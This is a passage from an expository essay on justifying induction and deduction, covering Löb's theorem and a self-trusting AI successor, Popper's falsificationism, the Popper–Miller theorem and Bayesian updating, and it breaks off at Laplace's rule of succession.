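Bloch, Pleitz, Pohlman and colleagues (2016), in *Deviant Rules*, found a different fault in modus morons, which is that it violates a condition logicians call harmony. Harmony requires that what one may infer from a statement containing a word such as "if" not go beyond what was needed to establish the statement. To establish "if A then B", one normally assumes A and derives B. Modus ponens then takes one from A to B, as the derivation already did, but modus morons takes one from B to A, which the derivation did not support. Haack (2016), in *The Grounds of Logic*, wrote that she had never thought modus morons a good rule. She compared it with "tonk", a connective that Arthur Prior invented as a warning. One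 may infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B", so a language that contained it would let anyone prove anything.

Harmony cannot help defend induction, because an inductive conclusion by definition goes beyond its premises. This is true of both the majority rule and the minority rule.

Some philosophers instead justify deduction by appealing to the meanings of logical words. Chapman (2006), in *Logic and The Limits of Explanation*, follows Paul Boghossian in holding that people who have the concept "if" are disposed to infer by modus ponens, and that this disposition is part of what the word means to them. They are therefore blameless in making such inferences even if they haven't first proved that the rule is sound. Chapman adds that they do know the inference is valid, but they escape the Tortoise's regress because this knowledge need not be among the premises. This approach is harder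 to apply to the minority forecaster, because "the outcome on day eleven will be 1" has the same meaning for both the minority and majority forecasters, yet they differ on whether it is true.

The claim that induction is no worse off than deduction is right in that neither can convince someone who refuses to use it. Marc Lange, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests as a possibility that the most we can ask of a fundamental form of reasoning is that it endorse itself. But counter-induction endorses itself too, so a defense of induction on these grounds also works for counter-induction. Doubting modus ponens would not help either forecaster, since both use it, as does Hume's argument.

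### Letting each support the other

If neither deduction nor induction can justify itself, each might still justify the other. Franz Huber, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* that they can, provided we first say what we want from them. He holds that a rule of reasoning is justified only as a means to some end.

He starts with a simple rule of induction, which endorses "all Fs are G" as long as no known F fails to be G. The goal he considers is to settle eventually on all the true generalisations and no false ones. If "all Fs are G" is true, no exception ever turns up, so a person who follows the rule endorses the generalisation from the start and never drops it. If it is false, an exception eventually turns up, and the person never endorses it again. The proof needs only deductive logic and some definitions, but the definitions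 assume that a world is a stream of data in which every relevant fact eventually arrives and that nobody forgets any of it.

The proof does not assume that nature is uniform, and it favours induction over one rival. A person who rejected each generalisation for as long as it had no exceptions would never settle on a true one. Huber also shows that, among the rules that endorse true generalisations as fast as possible, his alone drops false ones the fastest.

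The drawback of this speed is that the rule makes no definite forecast for day eleven. The record contains no days after the tenth, so it contains no exception to "every day after the tenth has outcome 1" or to "every day after the tenth has outcome 0". The rule therefore endorses both. Huber acknowledges that it endorses wildly bold generalisations, and he says that success in the long run and success in forecasting the next event are separate goals.

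To defend deduction, Huber points out that every deductive inference whose premises and conclusion we have been able to check has had either a false premise or a true conclusion. By his rule of induction, all deductive inferences do. This conclusion covers every deductive inference, whereas Haack thought induction could only show what usually happens. Huber grants that it is still weaker than what logicians claim, which is that true premises could not possibly lead to a false conclusion.

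He denies that the two arguments form a circle, because they serve different ends. He compares them with two friends, Ingrid and Desmond. If each says that everything the other says is true, we learn nothing. But Ingrid may vouch for Desmond's rules here and now, while Desmond vouches only that Ingrid will eventually settle on the truth. The comparison also shows the weakness of his position, since the arguments avoid a circle because neither establishes what the other needs. Ingrid vouches for Desmond today, and his assurance that she will be right eventually is no reason to believe what she says today.

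### Standards that need no argument

Strawson's claim that inductive standards are part of what "reasonable" means resembles the defence of modus ponens from the meaning of "if". Hutcheson (1985), in *Vindicating Strawson*, reconstructs Strawson's supporting argument, which his critics often leave out. Suppose that all the regularities we know of stopped tomorrow and the world became chaotic. Induction would then fail, so its success is contingent. But after enough chaos it would be reasonable to expect more chaos, and that expectation is inductive. Strawson concluded that induction is reasonable in every possible world, whether or not it succeeds there. He thought the traditional problem arose because people had merged the question of whether induction succeeds with the question of whether it is reasonable, and asked what the universe must be like for induction to be rational.

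Salmon complained that this makes our standards a convention. Laurence BonJour, an American epistemologist, raised a different objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that we want to know whether an inductive conclusion is likely to be true. Strawson kept success apart from reasonableness, so calling the majority forecast "reasonable" does not establish that 1 is the likelier outcome on day eleven. The gap between reasonableness and success is wider in the chaotic world, where Strawson's reasonable person keeps being wrong about particular events.

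Hutcheson answers that Strawson also had an argument about success. If any other method of finding out about the unobserved fails, we have no reason to rely on it, and if it succeeds, its record gives it inductive support. Hutcheson infers that if any method succeeds, induction does too, and that Strawson and Salmon disagreed mostly about words. The first inference does not hold for a single forecast. If the result on day eleven is 0, the minority forecaster is right and the majority forecaster is wrong, even if the majority forecaster could later have noticed its rival's success.

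Ludwig Wittgenstein offered another way to stop asking for arguments. He thought some principles are so basic that inquiry turns on them as a door turns on its hinges. In 2004 Crispin Wright developed this idea into an account of entitlement, a right to hold a proposition without basing it on an argument. He thought we are entitled to hold the uniformity principle. Others had earlier tried to list the assumptions that induction needs. Bertrand Russell arrived at five, and Arthur Burks thought different inductive methods might go with different sets of assumptions.

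Salmon complained in 1966, long before Wright's account of entitlement, that admitting postulates nobody can justify amounts to "making scientific method a matter of faith". Wright can rightly answer that an entitlement is a rational right and faith is not. Burks's suggestion raises a harder problem for Wright, because if several sets of assumptions are available, a minority forecaster can claim to be entitled to one of them. An account of entitlement ranks the two forecasters only if it includes a condition that uniformity meets and its reverse does not, and that condition would then need the defence that entitlement was meant to make unnecessary.

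### Löb's theorem

Mathematicians can say exactly what happens when a deductive system is used to justify itself. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms and rules for proving statements about whole numbers. Kurt Gödel found a way to translate statements about proofs into statements about numbers, so PA can prove things about what PA can prove. Yudkowsky, in *(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem*, points out that our trust in PA is partly inductive, because we generalise from our experience that everything PA has proved has turned out to be true. A proof in PA that everything PA proves is true would be better.

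Martin Löb showed that this is impossible except where it is useless. Write □X for "PA proves X". Löb's theorem is:

If PA proves "□X → X", then PA proves X.

Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove "if PA proves this statement, it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. For example, if PA could prove that any proof of 1 + 2 = 5 would be correct, it could also prove 1 + 2 = 5.

The proof uses three facts about PA. If PA proves X, it also proves □X. PA proves "□X → □□X", which is the same fact stated inside PA. And PA proves that its own theorems obey modus ponens, so from □(X → Y) and □X it can derive □Y. Now take any statement C for which PA proves "□C → C". Gödel's methods let us construct a sentence L that is equivalent, within PA, to "□L → C", or in words, "if PA proves this sentence, then C". The steps are:

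1. PA proves L → (□L → C), by the construction of L.
2. So PA proves □L → □(□L → C).
3. So PA proves □L → (□□L → □C), by modus ponens inside PA.
4. PA proves □L → □□L, so it proves □L → □C.
5. By assumption PA proves □C → C, so it proves □L → C.
6. But "□L → C" is equivalent to L, so PA proves L.
7. So PA proves □L, and with step 5 it proves C.

Yudkowsky compares L with the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", which seems to prove that Santa Claus exists. L avoids this paradox because it is about proof in a particular system rather than truth, and C follows only if PA already proves "□C → C".

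Yudkowsky drew the lesson in 2008 by comparing three systems. A system "trusts" PA if it has the axiom "if PA proves X, then X" for every statement X.

| System | Axioms | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| PA | The usual axioms of arithmetic | No known false theorem, but no general proof that its theorems are true |
| PA+1 | PA, plus trust in PA | More theorems than PA, including that PA is consistent |
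| Self-PA | PA, plus trust in Self-PA | Every statement, including 1 + 2 = 5 |

If PA is sound, so is PA+1, because its extra axioms, "if PA proves X, then X", are then true. Self-PA looks almost the same, but its extra axioms are about Self-PA itself. For every X, it has the axiom "if Self-PA proves X, then X". Löb's theorem also applies to stronger systems that contain PA, so Self-PA proves every X, including contradictions. Unlike Achilles' extra premises, which were useless but harmless, these axioms make the system inconsistent.

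Yudkowsky had this contrast in mind when he said that nobody should have to say "I believe because I believe". A statement becomes a theorem of PA only through a particular proof, and PA never relies on the general claim that its proofs are correct.

Löb's theorem does not show that PA is untrustworthy and, despite what the slogan suggests, it neither refutes nor supports inductive self-trust. It assumes that a system proves, without exception, that whatever it proves is true. A majority forecaster who infers from nine successes that the next forecast will probably succeed has allowed for failure, and nobody can derive every statement from "my forecasts are right about nine times in ten." Yudkowsky himself said that he uses induction to conclude that induction often works, that he had tried and failed to prove this inconsistent, and that he suspected it might be valid. He thought the distinction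 between using a framework and trusting oneself would matter even if Löb's theorem did not apply directly.

### An AI that must trust its successor

Löb's theorem does create a problem for an AI that takes an action only if it can prove the action is good, and that is meant to build a successor that works the same way. The AI cannot predict every proof its successor will find, so it needs a general guarantee that if the successor proves an action good, the action is good. Löb's theorem rules out this guarantee if both use the same logic. The AI can prove the guarantee for a successor with a weaker logic, as PA+1 can for PA. But the successor would face the same limit when building its own successor, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

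The problem arises even for a program that is only deciding whether to keep its own reasoning. In *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, a program considers replacing its proof engine with a random one to save energy. It must choose between two boxes, where one holds a nickel and the other means death. To show that the engine is worth keeping, it seems to need the statement "if my engine proves that box A is better, then box A is better". Once the engine had proved that, it would conclude that box A is better without any evidence about the boxes. One commenter objected that the program could work out the consequences of each choice, including the choice to become random. The post's author replied that trusting the result of that calculation raises the same problem, and suggested avoiding it by adding "probably" to the statement.

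Paul Christiano, an American AI researcher, found a way to do something like this in 2013 with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation Yudkowsky co-founded. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* explains the idea with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". The sentence is true if the system gives it 29% and false if the system gives it 30%. Christiano's solution is to give a system access to its own probabilities to any precision short of exactness. The system then gives the sentence almost exactly 30%, but cannot determine whether its own figure is slightly above or below that. The result shows that consistent probabilities of this kind exist, but not how to compute them, and the post says that the problem of the self-modifying AI was not yet solved.

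*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, describes an algorithm that can in principle calculate probabilities for mathematical claims. The algorithm simulates a market in which a share in a claim pays one dollar if the claim is proved and nothing if it is refuted. The share's price is the probability the algorithm gives to the claim. A separate program keeps producing proofs, while simple computer programs act as traders and look for patterns in the prices. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If nobody has computed some far-off digit of π and no trader can find a pattern in such digits, the price of "this digit is 7" should be about 10 cents.

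The market has a limited form of self-trust. Its current probability for a claim, conditional on its later probability for that claim being at least 80%, is roughly 80% or more. If this regularly failed, a trader could profit from the difference between today's prices and tomorrow's. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out this self-trust, because the market gives its future judgements only approximate weight and never proves that they are correct.

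The guarantees concern the long run, so they don't settle what to expect on day eleven, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Traders who lose their money drop out, so the market comes to favour those who have succeeded in the past, which on the ten-day record would be those who bet on 1. A follower of the minority rule would call this a mistake. The theorem doesn't show that the next price is a good one, because it guarantees only that no trader's gains against the market will grow without limit.

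According to LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this work appeared, the obstacle from Löb's theorem was a major concern at MIRI from about 2011 to 2016 but mattered much less after logical induction. Some researchers have since turned to Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem with a simpler proof. It states that if a system proves "□(□X → X) → X", it also proves X. According to LessWrong, the lemma might be extended to probabilities in a way that fails for Löb's theorem.

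### Proofs that readers can check

Deduction still lets us accept a proof without trusting the system that found it. A proof checker such as Lean takes a theorem and a proof, both written in a formal language, and tests each step against a fixed list of rules, rejecting the proof if any step breaks one. The result depends only on the steps, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician, a fraud or a language model wrote them. The checker also applies its rules instead of adding them as premises, so it avoids the endless series of premises that Achilles faced.

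Formal checking is useful when a language model writes the proof, because such models can produce fluent arguments that contain mistakes. Without a formal version, a reader has to follow the argument or rely on someone who has, and a tired referee can miss a wrong sign. A checker would reject the proof if the wrong sign made a step invalid.

Readers of a computer-checked proof still rely on experience. The checker is a program and can have bugs, so its designers keep the part that applies the rules small, and other people write independent checkers to test the same proofs. The computer could also malfunction, though a second run on another machine makes this an unlikely explanation for the proof passing. Readers trust both the checker and the computer because of their good records, and so rely on induction.

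No checker can determine whether the formal statement means what the author intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers gives 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. Someone who forgets this can state and correctly prove a theorem that differs from the one in the paper. A wrong sign in the formal statement itself could also go undetected. To catch such errors, a person has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

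A proof checker such as Lean could also check a proof of a forecast for day eleven. Given the premise that the more common outcome so far will occur again, Lean would accept a proof that day eleven brings a 1. It would equally accept a proof that day eleven brings a 0 if the premise were that the less common outcome comes next.

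## Popper's proposal to do without induction

A proof checker cannot choose between premises that lead to opposite forecasts. Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher of science, thought deduction could help by eliminating false premises. He agreed with Hume that nothing justifies induction, but argued that science has never needed it.

### Conjecture and refutation

Popper set out his method in *Logik der Forschung* (1934), published in English in 1959 as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. A scientist guesses at a theory, deduces a prediction from it and compares the prediction with what happens. If the prediction fails, the scientist rejects the theory by modus tollens, the rule for inferring "not A" from "if A then B" and "not B". If the prediction succeeds, the scientist keeps the theory for now and looks for a harder test. Popper did not count guessing as inference, so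 every inference in the procedure is deductive.

Popper's method relies on the fact that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while a thousand white swans do not prove it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he used this asymmetry to restate Hume's problem as the question of whether observations can justify the claim that a universal theory is true or the claim that it is false. They can show that it is false, so they can justify preferring an unrefuted theory to a refuted one.

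A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "The outcome is 1 every day" is falsifiable because one 0 would contradict it, whereas "the outcome is 1 or 0 every day" fits any record. Popper held that a theory must be falsifiable to count as scientific. His model was Albert Einstein. Norton recounts in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* that Einstein ended his 1916 survey of general relativity with three predictions, including that the sun's gravity bends starlight. Astronomers who measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919 could have refuted the theory, but their results agreed with it.

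Popper called a theory corroborated if it has survived severe tests. A test is severe if, without the theory, we would have expected a result that contradicts it. He insisted that corroboration is only a report on how a theory has done so far and does not make the theory probable.

Popper thought scientists should prefer improbable theories. A theory that rules out more possibilities has more content and more ways to fail. For the even forecaster, the claim that day eleven brings a 1 has probability 1/2, and the claim that days eleven to twenty all bring 1s has probability 1/1,024. The longer claim is more informative and easier to refute. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical trial. The hypothesis that the treatment makes exactly no difference to the expected outcome is precise,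 and it often gets probability zero whatever the data. The hypothesis that the treatment makes some difference is very likely true, but it predicts almost nothing.

*Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) traces part of Popper's hostility to probabilistic induction to his view that every universal law has prior probability zero. For example, the even forecaster assigns a probability of 1/2ⁿ to seeing a 1 on each of the next n days, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. No later evidence can raise a probability of zero. Other priors avoid this result, but they also need to be justified.

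### The two survivors

On the ten-day record, "1 every day" passes four tests and fails on day five. Two hypotheses that survive all ten days are:

- Steady: 1 every day except the fifth.
- Switching: 1 every day up to the tenth except the fifth, and 0 ever after.

The steady and switching hypotheses disagree about day eleven, but both fit every outcome so far, so refutation does not rank them. Content does not rank them either, because each specifies an outcome for every day and rules out every other sequence. They made the same predictions for the first ten days, so they have passed the same tests and are equally well corroborated. Rejecting contrived hypotheses would rule out both, since even the steady one makes an exception for day five that nobody had a reason to make until that day's outcome was known. Preferring the simpler hypothesis would break the tie, but only if simple hypotheses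 are more often right about unobserved days.

A follower of Popper can propose waiting for day eleven as a decisive test, since the outcome will refute one of the two hypotheses. But by then we no longer need the forecast, and a new pair of unrefuted hypotheses will disagree about day twelve.

Refutation also fails to favor either of the forecasters' rules over the other. Day five refutes the claim that the majority rule is always right, and day one refutes the same claim about the minority rule. A more sensible claim is that a rule will be right on most days in the long run, but no finite record can contradict that claim about either rule.

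Norton points out another problem with the definition of a severe test, which is that it requires us to say what we would have expected without the theory. Both survivors predicted a 1 on day ten. Someone who follows the majority rule would have expected a 1 anyway and would call this an easy test, while someone who follows the minority rule would have expected a 0 and would call it severe. People therefore have to choose between induction and counter-induction before they can agree on how well corroborated a theory is.

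### What a failed prediction refutes

Even the rejection of "1 every day" takes more than deduction. A theory usually yields a prediction only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work and that the observer wrote down the right result. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point in the early twentieth century, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended it. The deduction is:

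1. The theory and the auxiliary assumptions together entail the prediction.
2. The prediction is false.
3. So the theory and the auxiliary assumptions are not all true.

When a theory conflicts with a recorded observation, we cannot use modus tollens to decide which of the two to give up. A defender of "1 every day" can insist that the record-keeper made a mistake on day five. We might reject this excuse because the record-keeper has been reliable on other occasions, but that is an inductive reason. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach raised a similar objection in 1935, arguing that the evidence against a theory is itself only probable.

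Physicists do sometimes blame the evidence rather than the theory. In 1925 Dayton Miller, then president of the American Physical Society, reported that he had detected the earth's motion through the ether, the medium physicists had once thought carried light. His result contradicted special relativity. Popper praised Einstein for declaring at once that he would give up the theory if the result held up. Norton points out that Einstein also said, in the same statement, that there was practically no chance Miller was right and that readers would do well to bet against him. Einstein also kept an early version of his theory of gravity for two years after he and Michele Besso calculated, in 1913, that it accounted for only 18 of the 43 arcseconds per century by which Mercury's orbit departed from expectation.

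Popper answered that falsifiability is a logical relation between a theory and possible observations, and that scientists need further rules to decide when to reject a theory. One of his rules was that they may rescue a theory by changing an auxiliary assumption only if they can test the change independently. The defender of "1 every day" would then have to find other evidence of a recording mistake. This is good advice, but if the defender finds that the record-keeper made mistakes on other days, someone still has to judge whether those mistakes are evidence of a mistake on day five.

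### Acting on the best-tested theory

In *Rational Prediction* (1981), Salmon argued that Popper had nothing to offer people who must act on a forecast. Scientists testing a theory can learn as much from a failed prediction as from a successful one. But the physicists who built the first atomic pile, in Chicago, had to predict whether the chain reaction would stay under control, and they could not treat a wrong prediction as a useful refutation.

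Salmon presented Popper with a dilemma. If corroboration is only a report on past performance, it gives us no reason to prefer one theory's predictions to another's. If it does give us a reason, we are using induction, because we are treating past performance as a guide to future performance.

Popper replied that we should not rely on any theory, because nobody can show that a theory is true. But since we have to choose, we should prefer the best-tested theory, and he knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. His colleague John Watkins similarly argued that a person forced to choose between two hypotheses should take the better corroborated one, having "nothing else to go on". Salmon pointed out that such a person could also toss a coin or pick the hypothesis with fewer letters. Watkins must have meant that there is no other rational basis for the choice, which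 assumes that corroboration is a rational basis. And if no method has a rational basis, Popper's claim that he knew of nothing more rational than critical discussion could equally be made about trusting fortune cookies.

Another of Popper's answers was that critics of any practical proposal will draw on the best-tested theories, so a proposal that ignores those theories will fail under criticism. He said critics should draw on them because rational people adopt critical methods that have themselves survived severe criticism. This resembles the rule-circular defence of induction, because it recommends methods on the ground that they have survived. Someone who trusted the theories with the worst records could use them to criticise proposals, and the proposals Popper favours would then fail.

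Other critical rationalists, as Popper's followers call themselves, have questioned the demand for reasons. David Miller, Popper's student and collaborator, wrote that "the mission is to classify truths, not to certify them". On this view, a person who conjectures that a theory is true can use its forecasts without any further reason to trust them. The position is consistent, but someone who conjectures that the switching hypothesis is true can equally well adopt it. Alan Musgrave, another follower, held that a hypothesis's survival of criticism can make it reasonable to believe without being evidence that it is true. BonJour's complaint about Strawson applies here too, since we wanted to know which outcome is more likely.

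In *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010), a discussion on a critical rationalist website, one contributor argued that we would never decide anything if we had to prove every premise of a decision or show it to be probable. Another replied that we normally stop such a regress of justification by looking. For example, we justify the claim that there are two bottles of milk in the fridge by opening the door. The reply added that if Popper has facts firm enough to refute a theory, those facts are also firm enough to stop a regress. This is a good answer for the claim about the milk, but we can't justify a prediction by looking at the future in advance.

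Norton applies Salmon's objection to climate science. The 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change labels many of its findings with terms such as "very likely", which means a probability of 90 to 100 per cent. Governments would have little reason to act on the panel's forecasts if it could say only that nobody had refuted them yet.

### Evidence that leaves the order unchanged

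One alternative is to give each hypothesis a probability and let the evidence change it. Popper had two arguments that this would not amount to induction either. The simpler one concerns hypotheses that entail the evidence. Write P(h) for the prior probability of a hypothesis h, and P(h | x) for its posterior probability after evidence x. Bayes's theorem relates them:

P(h | x) = P(x | h) × P(h) / P(x)

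If h entails x, then P(x | h) is 1, so the posterior is P(h) / P(x). This is higher than the prior if P(h) is above zero and x was not already certain, which looks like inductive support. But if two hypotheses both entail x, we divide both priors by the same number, and so

P(h₁ | x) / P(h₂ | x) = P(h₁) / P(h₂)

Suppose the steady hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.02, the switching hypothesis 0.001, and the ten-day record 0.1. The posteriors are then 0.2 and 0.01. Both hypotheses are ten times as probable as before, but the steady one is still twenty times as probable as the switching one. If the priors had been swapped, the switching hypothesis would have remained twenty times as probable as the steady one.

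Popper called this result "shattering". Martin and colleagues report that he thought the evidence available in 1917 fit Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity equally well, so a preference based on probabilities could only have come from the priors. The example is poor because Einstein's theory already accounted for Mercury's orbit and Newton's did not, but the mathematics does not depend on the example.

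*Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction* (2021) concludes from the preserved ratio that probabilistic induction is impossible. That conclusion is too strong, because evidence can change the ranking of hypotheses that give it different probabilities. If each day independently has a 0.9 chance of a 1, the probability of the exact ten-day record is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. If the chance is 0.5, the probability is about 0.001. The record therefore raises the odds of the 0.9 hypothesis against the 0.5 hypothesis about fortyfold. But a hypothesis on which the chance is 0.9 through day ten and 0.1 afterwards also gives the record a probability of about 0.039. The record cannot change the odds between this hypothesis and the constant 0.9 hypothesis, so Popper was right that any preference between those two has to come from the priors.

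### The Popper–Miller theorem

Popper and Miller (1983), in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, granted that evidence can make a hypothesis more probable but denied that any of the increase is inductive. They start by splitting a hypothesis h into two claims, "h or x" and "h or not x", which are together equivalent to h.

The evidence x entails "h or x", so they regarded support for that claim as deductive. The claim "h or not x" means the same as "if x, then h", and it is the least that someone who already has x must add in order to obtain h. Popper and Miller took it to be the part of h that goes beyond the evidence. They then proved that x never makes this part more probable:

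1. "h or not x" is false only if x is true and h is false, so its prior is 1 − P(x)(1 − P(h | x)).
2. Once we know x, "h or not x" is true only if h is, so its posterior is P(h | x).
3. The posterior minus the prior is −(1 − P(x))(1 − P(h | x)).

Neither bracket can be negative, so the probability falls unless x was already certain or makes h certain.

For example, let x be "day eleven brings a 1" and h be "days eleven and twelve both bring 1s". For the even forecaster, P(x) is 0.5 and P(h) is 0.25. Because h entails x, the claim "h or x" is equivalent to x. The claim "h or not x" means that if day eleven brings a 1, day twelve does too.

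| Claim | Before day eleven | After a 1 on day eleven | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| h or x | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| h or not x | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

The changes in the probabilities of the two parts add up to the change in the probability of h. Popper and Miller concluded that all probabilistic support is deductive, and that evidence always counts against the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence.

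The mathematics is correct, so critics have attacked the interpretation. Richard Jeffrey, I. J. Good and Isaac Levi replied in *Nature* in 1984, and Michael Redhead followed in 1985. According to *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction*, an essay on the later debate, philosophers have almost uniformly rejected the idea that "h or not x" is the part of h that goes beyond x. The main reason is that some consequences of h follow from x and "h or not x" together but from neither alone.

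"Day twelve brings a 1" is a consequence of this kind, and it goes beyond what happened on day eleven. After seeing a 1 on day eleven, the even forecaster leaves the probability of a 1 on day twelve at 0.5, but a forecaster who learns from experience might raise it to 0.6. For the second forecaster, the probability of "h or not x" would still fall from 0.8 to 0.6, even though the forecaster had become more confident about a day nobody had seen. It would fall because a 0 on day eleven would have made "h or not x" true, and that possibility has been ruled out.

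In another argument, Popper and Miller assumed, citing later work by Levi, that evidence gives equal inductive support to any two hypotheses that are equivalent given that evidence. According to the essay on the debate, this assumption fails when the evidence refutes a hypothesis. After a 1 on day eleven, "0 on both days" and "0 on day eleven" are equivalent, because both are false. For the even forecaster, the 1 lowers the probability of "0 on both days" by 0.25 and that of "0 on day eleven" by 0.5. If the inductive part of the change is the same for both, "0 on both days" must have gained deductive support from evidence that refuted it.

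Good complained in 1990 that x entails "h or x" whatever h is, even if x refutes h. The essay defends Popper and Miller on this point, because a refuted theory can have parts worth keeping. For example, evidence that space is not Euclidean leaves intact every theorem that does not need the parallel postulate.

In 1987 Popper and Miller accepted the facts as their critics had described them, but replied that nobody had found evidence that supported a hypothesis without sharing any consequences with it. But "day eleven brings a 1" and "day twelve brings a 1" share the consequence that at least one of the two days brings a 1, and similar reasoning applies to almost any forecast and its evidence. Their standard therefore excludes ordinary predictions from the start. They also challenged their critics to find a better definition of the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence. The challenge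 was fair, but their own definition could still be wrong even if nobody found a better one.

### A measure of support without priors

Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is disputed, but they treat Popper's arguments as reasons to look for a measure of support that is not a probability. Their measure needs no priors. For each basic hypothesis, they assume it is true and calculate the probability of a result that fits it no better than the actual result does. This probability is a p-value, and they call it the hypothesis's possibility. The possibility of a compound hypothesis is the highest among the basic hypotheses it covers. The support for a hypothesis h is 1 minus the possibility of "not h".

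Suppose that each day independently has the same unknown chance of a 1, and that nine of ten days give a 1. Let h be the hypothesis that the chance is above one half. Of the chances that h excludes, one half has the highest possibility. If the chance is one half, the results that fit no better than the observed one are zero, one, nine and ten 1s. Their total probability is 22/1,024, or about 0.02, so the support for h is 1 − 0.02, or about 0.98.

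This measure avoids both of Popper's criticisms. Two basic hypotheses that each entail the evidence both have possibility 1, so neither gains support merely by fitting it. The support for "h or not x" can rise even though its probability cannot. Martin and colleagues also point out that joining many weak hypotheses cannot produce strong support, because the measure takes the highest of their possibilities instead of adding them.

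The figure of 0.98 depends on assuming that the chance is the same every day. Martin and colleagues state that their model does not allow the experiment to change from one trial to the next. If we add the steady and switching hypotheses to the basic ones, both have possibility 1, and support for a 1 on day eleven falls to zero. The measure therefore favours the majority forecaster only if we have already ruled out a switch.

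### Whether machine learning refutes Popper

Machine learning programs find patterns in data and apply them to new cases, often with great success. In *Induction, Popper, and Machine Learning* (2021), Bruce Nielson and Daniel Elton asked how to reconcile this with Popper's rejection of induction. Vaden Masrani, a critical rationalist who works in machine learning, criticised their paper in *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*, which includes their responses.

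Masrani points out that Popper believed in "inductive machines — of a certain kind". Popper described one that detects balls of different metals and colours as they roll out of a pipe, one every second. By counting them, it could discover, for example, that steel balls always come in threes. He accepted that such a machine learns from experience, but said it succeeds because its builders have given it a world that suits its rule. Nobody can find out by induction whether the world is suitable. The majority forecaster is a very simple machine of this sort, suited to the ten-day record but not to the alternating one. Masrani argues that machine learning likewise works because researchers choose datasets in which induction will succeed.

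This explains how programs can succeed on data that researchers have chosen, but people also rely on them for data that do not exist yet. Masrani gives the example of a hospital that calculates how many nurses it will need by assuming that next December's visits will resemble those of earlier Decembers. He says the assumption is strictly false but still useful. The calculation may be deductive, but the hospital also needs a reason to plan on this assumption rather than another, which is Salmon's objection again.

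Nielson replied that he had been discussing a different question. Popper had endorsed the psychologist Donald Campbell's claim that every increase in knowledge comes from generating variants and keeping the better ones. Nielson offered linear regression as a possible counterexample, because a program can find the best-fitting line by solving equations, without trying others. Masrani thought Campbell's description was so broad that it fits almost any algorithm. If Nielson is right, Popper was wrong about how learning has to work. But a fitted line can still give wrong predictions for new cases, however the program found it, so the example does not justify induction.

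The physicist David Deutsch, a well-known critical rationalist, holds that people create knowledge by guessing explanations and criticising them, and that nobody can derive explanations from data. In 2012 he argued that programs built on inductivist lines would not achieve general intelligence. If they did, his prediction would be wrong, but their success would not show that past data justify their forecasts. Deutsch also says a good explanation must be hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil it. This counts against the switching hypothesis, which could just as easily put the switch after day twelve. But the steady hypothesis does not explain its exception on day five either. To rank the two by Deutsch's standard, we would need to know something about what produces the outcomes.

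In 2025 researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere released POPPER, a system in which language models test a hypothesis by trying to refute it. The models derive implications of the hypothesis and design statistical tests of them. Each test targets a null hypothesis, roughly that the implied effect does not exist, and the system combines the results while limiting the rate of false positives. If the combined evidence against the null hypotheses is strong enough, the system counts the original hypothesis as validated. Popper would have accepted the attempts at refutation but not the validation, which treats evidence from tested cases as support for a claim about untested ones.

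## Bayesian updating and the choice of prior

Bayesians give each hypothesis a probability and revise it as evidence comes in, so that tested cases can count for or against claims about untested ones. The method is named after Thomas Bayes, an English minister whose essay on it appeared in 1764, after his death. Bayes may have been answering Hume. Martin and colleagues cite evidence that he had his solution by about 1749, a year after Hume's *Enquiry*. But Wu (2026) points out in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* that the documents show only that Richard Price later used the result against Hume, and that Bayes's own motive is more speculative.

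### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the theorem behind Popper's argument that evidence leaves some rankings unchanged. It gives the posterior probability of a hypothesis h after evidence x:

P(h | x) = P(x | h) × P(h) / P(x)

P(h) is the prior. The likelihood, P(x | h), is the probability of getting x if h is true, and P(x) is the average of the likelihoods of all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Bayesians add to Bayes' theorem a rule called conditionalisation, under which someone who learns x and nothing else should adopt P(h | x) as their new probability of h.

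Suppose someone considers only three hypotheses about the ten-day record, that the chance of a 1 is 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 every day, and gives each a prior of 1/3.

| Chance of a 1 each day | Prior | Likelihood of the record | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.0387 | 0.975 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.00098 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.0000000009 | almost 0 |

To forecast day eleven, this person averages the three chances, weighted by their posteriors, and gets about 0.89 for a 1. The evidence multiplies the odds of the 0.9 hypothesis against the 0.1 hypothesis by about 43 million, so even someone who had favoured 0.1 by a thousand to one would now expect a 1. But all three hypotheses imply that the chance on day eleven is the same as on the days before, and the record did nothing to establish that.

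### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered every chance between 0 and 1 and treated them all as equally likely at the start. Zabell (1989) derives the forecast that follows. After r successes in m trials, the probability of a success on the next trial is

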